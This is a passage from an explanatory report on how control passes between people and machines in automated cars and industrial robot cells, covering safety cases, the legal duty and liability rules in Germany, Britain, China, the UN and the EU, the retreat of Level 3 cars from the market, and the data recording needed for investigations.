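A safety case connects these pieces of evidence in a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, by Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues at the University of York (2026), provides a safety case pattern for autonomous systems. It divides the main claim into two parts, that the system is safe within its defined operating conditions and that it remains safe outside them. The second part is particularly relevant to hand-overs because many of them happen at the edge of those conditions.

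The conditions have to be detailed enough to include whatever affects safety. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an office robot whose designers list "doors" without mentioning translucent ones, which certain sensors can't detect. In a robot cell, "person" has to include someone kneeling.

One example is the restart of the flywheel-cover cell after an operator has fitted a cover. We assume that the designer has added a sensor that covers the whole floor, a key for each person who enters, and a horn that sounds before the arm moves.

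The claim is that the robot starts with someone within its reach no more than once in 10 million restarts. This limit is an example, and under SACE the developer should decide beforehand what counts as safe enough.

The safety case applies to normal production with up to four trained operators, covers weighing up to 20 kg and an undamaged fence. Fault clearing needs a separate safety case.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Trigger for revision |
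|---|---|---|
| Readiness: everyone has left before the robot restarts | Sensor tests with people standing, kneeling and hidden by the cover; counts of people who enter without a key | The sensor blocks more restarts than expected |
| Timing: anyone still inside has time to press a stop button after the horn sounds | Times for the slowest people from the worst positions; stopping times with the heaviest cover | A new gripper, cover or speed |
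| Shared understanding of the mode: operators know whether the robot is off, waiting or about to move | Trials in which operators have to name the mode at unexpected moments | Someone walks up to a waiting robot; a change to the lamps or modes |
| Fallback: the robot stops before it reaches anyone who is still inside | Fault tests of the sensor and brakes; a search for unsafe sequences | A failed stop or a bypassed sensor |

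Gopinath and Johansen's original cell would fail the first row, because its two button presses don't prove that the other operators have left. Writing out the case reveals this gap before anyone gets hurt.

A takeover in a car needs the same four sub-claims but different evidence. The Gothenburg experiment could support the timing sub-claim, but only for requests that come well before the hazard and at speeds up to about 70 km/h. It would be weak support for a motorway system that operates at 130 km/h.

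Developers often leave people's working conditions out of safety arguments. Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025) reviewed 22 demonstrator projects from a safety programme at York in *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*. Only a minority took a human-centred approach to safety analysis, and only one, on AI for ambulance calls, used a method to study the wider work system, which includes people's tasks, tools, surroundings and organisation. Another project used a neural network to predict how drivers would take over and called its framework human-centred. Preston and colleagues disagreed because studying how a driver interacts with the software is only part of a human-centred approach.

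The reviewers favour human-centred methods and looked at research projects from a single programme, so their figures don't show how common the omission is in industry. The omission still matters, as Ajin shows. The plant's written lockout procedure would have looked like good evidence in a safety case, but supervisors and workers routinely ignored it. Evidence for a restart should therefore include observations of what people do on an ordinary shift, particularly when production is behind schedule.

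### Keeping the case up to date

SACE covers only the work before a system enters service. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that the developer must maintain the safety case throughout the system's life. A car's software may change overnight while the driver keeps her old habits, so an update that changes a mode or a warning should trigger new tests of whether drivers understand the change.

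*CUBICS* proposes a continuous version of this. For each situation, such as heavy rain, the system keeps estimates of how safely it behaves and how often the situation occurs, and updates both as data come in. An estimate that gets worse can then trigger a review before a crash happens.

A plant can do something similar by counting errors. In the one-minute cell, the assumed error rate gives about one error in ten shifts. If that rate is right, fewer than 2% of ten-shift periods will have four or more errors, so four would be a good reason to investigate. This works only if the plant records the errors that the safeguard catches. A plant that counts only injuries could wait years for evidence of a problem, because even a safeguard that missed one error in 100 instead of one in 1,000 would let an error through only about once every 1,040 shifts.

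## Settling who is responsible at each moment

Even a well-tested transfer will sometimes fail, and someone then has to establish who was responsible at the time. Three things can pass between a person and a machine, often at different moments:

- physical control, meaning whose commands are moving the car or the robot arm
- the duty to act, meaning what someone must do by law, such as watching the road or taking the wheel
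- liability for harm, meaning who pays compensation or faces punishment afterwards

A machine can have only physical control. Nobody can fine a car or sue a robot, so any duty or liability the driver no longer has must go to a company, an owner or an insurer.

### A Level 3 takeover, second by second

Suppose a driver is reading while her Level 3 car travels at 130 km/h, and the car signals her to take over. If she hasn't responded after 10 seconds, the car brakes to a stop.

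| Moment | Physical control | Duty to act | Who may be liable for a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the request | System | She may read, but must notice a request or an obvious fault | Owner or insurer for compensation; manufacturer if the system was defective |
| 3 seconds after the request | System | She must prepare to take over | The same parties, and the driver if she delays without good reason |
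| 6 seconds, if she has taken the wheel | Driver | She must drive carefully | Driver, and the manufacturer if a defect put her in danger |
| 12 seconds, if she hasn't responded | System, which is braking | She should already have taken over | Any of them, depending on the country and on why she didn't respond |

The driver has a duty to act several seconds before she has physical control. If she never responds to the request to take over, she still has that duty while the car steers and brakes. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) says an activated lane-keeping system has "primary control" of the vehicle, but this description doesn't determine who pays for a crash.

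There is also no agreed term for the person who must be ready to take over driving. FAME's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), an entry in a European glossary, describes this person as a user who becomes a driver when they start to perform part of the driving task. German law calls them the driver throughout, and British law uses a new term, "user-in-charge".

### Germany and Britain

Germany's Road Traffic Act has covered automated driving systems since 2017. Anyone who activates and uses one is still legally the driver. The driver may turn their attention away from the traffic, but must take over without undue delay when the system signals them to, or when it is obvious that the conditions for using it no longer exist.

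"Without undue delay" means without culpable delay, not within a fixed number of seconds. The magazine readers in Eriksson's experiment took a median of about 6 seconds to take over, so a driver who needs that long to put down her book has probably done nothing wrong, but one who finishes the page first is probably at fault. A driver who has fainted isn't at fault for failing to respond.

Compensation depends less on these details. The vehicle's registered keeper is liable for injuries even if nobody was at fault, and the driver is liable too unless she can show she wasn't at fault. An injured pedestrian therefore doesn't have to prove who was steering. The keeper's insurer can pay and then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

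While an authorised system is driving, Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the user-in-charge from prosecution for offences that arise from how the car drives, such as speeding. A company, the authorised self-driving entity, answers to the regulator for the system's behaviour. The user-in-charge is still responsible for matters such as insurance and the condition of the car, and can lose the immunity by tampering with the system.

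After a takeover request, the driver keeps her immunity until a stated transition period ends. In the example above, she would still have it 6 seconds after the request but not 12 seconds after, even though the car is still physically in control then. A German court would instead ask whether she was to blame for any delay in taking over. The British rule is easier to apply, but it is fair only if the period is long enough for slow drivers.

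The Act is not yet fully in force, so no driver has this immunity today. The government has been aiming for the second half of 2027. Under a separate British law from 2018, if an insured automated vehicle causes a crash while driving itself, the insurer compensates the victims and can then claim against whoever was responsible.

### Assisted driving leaves the duty with the driver

At Level 2, the car takes over physical control but the driver remains responsible, even when the car starts a manoeuvre itself. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers driver control assistance systems, describes this as "no transfer in the driver's responsibility".

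The regulation relies heavily on the driver. Traffic rules vary so much between countries that the system may not comply with all of them, and the driver's continued involvement is supposed to make up for this. Yet UNECE also expects that drivers will supervise less as systems improve, and acknowledges that driver monitoring can't directly assess whether a driver is mentally engaged. The manufacturer has to provide clear information and avoid misleading terms in its marketing, but no approval authority can guarantee that drivers read or understand the information.

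A UN working party endorsed wider permissions for these systems in January 2026. The European Transport Safety Council objected in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door* (2026), calling the resulting "Level 2++" technology risky. The driver's legal duty stays the same even as such a car takes over more of the driving.

### The new UN regulation on automated driving

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported the June vote for Regulation No. 185, on automated driving systems. The United Nations (2026) notified the participating countries of the draft on 30 July. The regulation will be adopted and enter into force unless more than a fifth of those countries object within six months, so it can't apply before the end of January 2027.

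The regulation separates features that need a fallback user from those that don't. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, a feature that needs one must check that the person is ready before it transfers control. If nobody responds, the car must bring itself to a safe state. Holzer's *UN Adopts Regulations for Automated Vehicles* reports that drivers must also get timely, understandable warnings.

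The readiness check includes where the person is looking. A proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs defines the relevant area as the windscreen, side windows, mirrors and instrument display. Depending on the situation, the person may need to look at only one of these zones or at several. One might be reasonable for a planned exit on an empty road, but a driver who has to change lanes can't check for a car beside her by glancing at the instruments.

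Under draft guidance, if a police officer signals the car to pull over, a system with a fallback user may respond by transferring control to that user. An assessor should add this to the list of transfers, because the user may have to take the wheel while working out why a police car is behind her.

The working group's list of provisions to amend or improve includes transitions from automated driving to driver assistance. These transitions are particularly risky because the car may keep steering even though the driver must supervise it again. According to GlobalAutoRegs, at least two rounds of amendments are planned, with final drafts due by January 2029.

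Once in force, the regulation will only set conditions for approving vehicles. Each country will still decide who pays for a crash and who commits an offence.

### China's permits, court rulings and draft law

China's industry ministry issued its first Level 3 permits on 15 December 2025, for pilots of two models in designated areas of Beijing and Chongqing. In *当汽车越来越智能，谁为方向盘上的风险买单*, an interview with three legal practitioners in the Chinese legal newspaper 法治日报, a lawyer for the carmaker Geely says that every car on sale to the public is still Level 2 or below. About 70% of new cars in China have a Level 2 system.

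For these cars, the person who activates the system remains the driver. The Supreme People's Court made this clear in a guiding case about a man who had been drinking. He turned on his car's driver assistance, used a device to get around the monitoring, moved to the passenger seat and fell asleep. The car eventually stopped in the road, and passers-by called the police. He was sentenced to a month and a half in detention and a fine of 4,000 yuan for dangerous driving.

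Civil liability is easier to divide. The court's 2026 opinion on disputes involving AI lets victims claim against the manufacturer or seller if a defect caused the crash, without having to prove negligence. If a driver's mistake also contributed, the driver can be liable as well. For example, if a driver fell asleep and the system failed to sound an alarm it should have given, a court would divide the compensation according to how much each party contributed to the crash.

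If a Level 2 system runs a red light, the driver gets the fine and the penalty points. A former prosecutor in the interview sees no way under current law to transfer these penalties to the manufacturer.

A draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, which went to the legislature for a first reading in August 2026, would change this for automated driving. It has a separate chapter on automated vehicles, which covers who is responsible for violations. Huang (2026), in *China shifts autonomous driving liability to automakers in draft traffic law*, reports that Beijing appears inclined to make the carmaker liable while a Level 3 system is active. If it does, a fraction of a second at the takeover could decide whether the carmaker or the driver is liable.

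China is also preparing national safety requirements for automated driving systems. Its representative told a UN working party in January that the requirements build on the UN draft and add more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

### Level 3 cars have almost left the market

Until this year, BMW and Mercedes were the only makers offering Level 3 in Germany, as heise's *Autonomous Driving* reports. Mercedes also had the only certified Level 3 system available to US drivers, according to TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*. Both makers have now dropped Level 3 from their revised models.

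| Maker | System | What happened | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes | Drive Pilot | Not offered on the new S-Class or revised EQS | Cost, limited use and changes of supplier |
| BMW | Personal Pilot L3 | Dropped from the 2026 update of the 7 Series | Little demand and limited benefit to customers |
| Stellantis | AutoDrive | Shelved before any car with its Level 3 feature went on sale | Cost, technical difficulty and uncertain demand |

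The Chinese cars are still in pilots, so it seems nobody can buy a newly launched Level 3 model in any of these three countries. Cars sold earlier still have the feature, so their owners need to know its rules.

The systems cost a lot for what they did. BMW charged €6,000 for one that worked at up to 60 km/h on suitable motorways. S&P Global (2026) attributes customers' disappointment partly to the systems regularly deactivating, which would have required drivers to take over often. TechInsights' *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026) argues that BMW had managed the hand-over problem but had not solved it.

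Liability may also have played a part. 快科技's *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026), a Chinese news report on the three withdrawals, says carmakers face higher testing costs and greater legal risk once responsibility shifts to the car. A Level 2 system avoids much of this because the driver must keep supervising, even if the car can handle city streets.

WardsAuto reported early in 2026 that Mercedes was still developing a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph. By November, the company's technology chief was talking about skipping Level 3 and going straight to Level 4, with production cars after 2030, according to 快科技's *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026).

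### Who is responsible for a robot cell

A worker who takes hold of a robot arm gains physical control of it, but most of the legal duties stay where they were:

| Party | Main duty | Example from the flywheel-cover cell |
|---|---|---|
| Robot manufacturer | Supply a robot with reliable safety functions and instructions for building it into a cell | The arm stops when it receives a stop signal |
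| Integrator | Assess and reduce the risks of the complete cell | The robot can't restart with someone inside |
| Employer | Provide suitable equipment, maintain it, train people and check that they work safely | Supervisors don't let anyone skip a step when production is late |
| Worker | Take reasonable care, in line with training and instructions | The operator looks around before confirming that he has finished |

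The EU's Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive, applies from 20 January 2027 (corrected from 14 January). It covers the design and supply of machines, including robot cells. An integrator who assembles a cell from a robot, a gripper and a conveyor normally has the manufacturer's duties for the whole cell, as does an employer who builds one for its own use.

An employer can also take on these duties later by making a substantial modification. This is a change the manufacturer didn't plan for, which creates a new hazard or increases a risk and requires significant new protective measures. Adding hand-guiding to a cell designed to run behind a closed fence would probably count, but replacing a worn gripper with an identical one wouldn't.

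The regulation also has a rule for starting a machine, much like the one in the 2006 directive. The operator must be able to make sure from the control position that nobody is in a danger zone, or the control system must prevent a start while someone is there. If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning first, and people must have time to get out or stop it. The designer therefore has to address the risk that an operator forgets a colleague in the danger zone before the machine is put into use.

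Workplace law starts from the employer, who chooses the equipment, sets the pace and decides how many people work in the cell. It has no general rule that transfers the legal duty to the operator when the lamp turns green and back when the operator leaves. Driving law needs such a rule because it starts from an individual driver with personal duties to everyone else on the road. When a machine does the driving, the law has to establish which of those duties the driver still has.

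The EU's 1989 framework directive on safety at work makes employers responsible for safety in every aspect related to the work, and workers' own obligations don't reduce that responsibility. The US authorities likewise took action against Ajin after Regina Elsea's death, although she and her colleagues had skipped the lockout.

This protects workers from taking all the blame, but it can leave it unclear who should do a task. In the flywheel-cover cell, "the operators" are meant to watch for people while the light curtain is muted, so each may assume that someone else is doing it. The employer should give the job to a named person on each shift, and remains responsible for making sure that the person can do it.

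### The moral crumple zone

After a failure, people often blame whoever was closest to the controls. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her comparison, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technological system and the organisations behind it.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. They made serious mistakes, but blaming only those mistakes ignores why they were so badly placed to take over.

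The crash in Anhui shows how this can happen on a road. The driver had taken control just before the car hit the barrier, so he would be held responsible if the only test were who was in control at impact.

Researchers at Delft University of Technology propose meaningful human control as a remedy. In TU Delft's *Ensuring that humans don’t become a machine's moral crumple zone* (2023), David Abbink, a professor of human-robot interaction, explains four conditions:

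- The designers define the situations in which a person has to take over, and what the person and the machine are each responsible for.
- The people involved and the system have compatible ideas of the task, their roles and each other's limits.
- A person's responsibility is in proportion to their ability and authority to control the system.
- At least one person who is aware of their moral responsibility can be linked to whatever the system does.

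The third condition is the most useful for judging a takeover. On this view, a driver isn't responsible for a crash if she didn't have enough time to regain control. The result depends on when we start measuring that time. The Anhui driver had almost no chance to regain control after the warning, but he may have had a realistic one earlier, while he was supposed to be supervising the car.

Attention drifts during supervision, so an investigator should consider the whole period and ask what the driver could have noticed, what the car led him to expect, and when he could still have avoided the barrier.

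Intuition is a poor guide to who is responsible. In simulation studies at Delft, people held the driver responsible even when they knew this was unreasonable. Courts and company investigators could easily make the same mistake.

### The case for a clear duty on the person

Abbink acknowledges that some people think the law should simply settle who is responsible, and there are good reasons for this view. A driver needs to know before she sets off whether she may read on the way, and a police officer can't assess her mental workload at the roadside. If responsibility depended on how capable she was at each moment, she might also escape blame by making herself less capable, for example by going to sleep.

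The man in the Chinese guiding case could not realistically intervene from the passenger seat, but that cannot excuse him, because he put himself there. A clear duty on whoever activates the system covers such cases and discourages people from buying devices to fool the monitoring.

A duty prevents accidents only if people can perform it. Telling a driver that she must take over within 2 seconds won't make her able to do so, and a manufacturer that can rely on her liability has less reason to improve the warning. The better rule is a clear duty that begins only after a request she can perceive and that gives her enough time to respond. Britain's transition period comes close to this.

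For Level 2, it makes sense to keep the duty to supervise with the driver and to hold the manufacturer liable for a design that predictably lets her attention lapse. Victims shouldn't have to wait for the two to settle their dispute, which is a strong argument for having an insurer pay first.

### What a record must hold

None of these rules can work without evidence of what happened during the transition. A single entry for "system on" or "system off" at impact isn't enough. The record has to let an investigator answer separate questions about physical control, the duty to act and the cause of the harm:

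| Question | Car | Robot cell |
|---|---|---|
| Who was in physical control? | Mode changes, steering and pedal inputs from both parties | Operating mode, enabling switches, arm position and speed |
| Did the receiver get a request or warning? | When each signal began, what kind it was and whether it worked | Lamp and horn signals, and whether they worked |
| Was the receiver ready? | Gaze, hands, seat position and belt | Who was inside, according to the sensors and keys |
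| What did the machine detect? | When it first detected the hazard and what it did next | Which sensors were active, muted or faulty |
| Who started the transfer? | The driver's input or the system's reason for the request | Which control someone used, and where |
| What rules was the machine following? | Software version and limits at the time | Program version and safety settings |

All the entries need a common clock. If the camera's clock runs a second behind the steering log's, a takeover and a swerve could appear in the wrong order.

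The record must also start early enough. One proposal for the new UN regulation, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require images from 7 seconds before a triggering event to 7 seconds after it. If the triggering event is a crash 11 seconds after a takeover request, the required images begin 4 seconds after the request. They might show the driver reaching for the wheel but not what she was doing when the request came.

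For the 130 km/h example, a more useful log would cover at least the 49 seconds before a crash. That allows 30 seconds to show whether the driver was available before the request, 10 seconds for the time budget and 9 seconds for the car to brake to a stop. The log would not need video for the whole period.

Germany requires cars with automated driving systems to store the position and time whenever control changes between driver and system, the system requests a takeover, or the system has a technical fault. These records show the order of events, but not whether the driver could see the hazard or reach the wheel.

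The car also needs a trigger for saving the data. In San Antonio, the module that would have logged a collision warning saved nothing from the crash. Industry groups have told the UN working group that sudden deceleration is too sensitive a trigger for heavy vehicles, because ordinary braking could fill the memory with irrelevant events.

Records can also be wrong. The gadgets sold in China to fool systems that check for hands on the wheel imitate the weight and electrical signal of a hand, so a log could show a hand on the wheel while the driver was asleep in the passenger seat. An investigator should compare the hand signal with data from the seat sensor and camera.

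Access to records can be as much of a problem as their accuracy, because the manufacturer often holds the evidence about its own liability. 郑 (2026), *当汽车越来越智能，谁为方向盘上的风险买单*, carries a longer version of the interview, in which the Geely lawyer advises drivers to save their dashcam footage and immediately ask the manufacturer to preserve the activation status, system logs and takeover requests. If the manufacturer refuses, drivers can ask the authorities or a court to order it to hand over the records.

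New EU product liability rules give manufacturers a stronger reason to disclose evidence. For products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, courts must presume that a product was defective if the company fails to disclose evidence it was ordered to produce.

Robot cells have weaker recording requirements. The Machinery Regulation requires some safety systems with self-evolving behaviour to record data on their safety decisions and keep it for a year, but the rule doesn't cover an ordinary cobot that follows a fixed program. At Ajin, investigators could follow people's movements because a security camera happened to film them. An employer who wants to know how a robot restarted with someone inside has to specify the log when ordering the cell, and the log has to include who was still inside when someone pressed the button.
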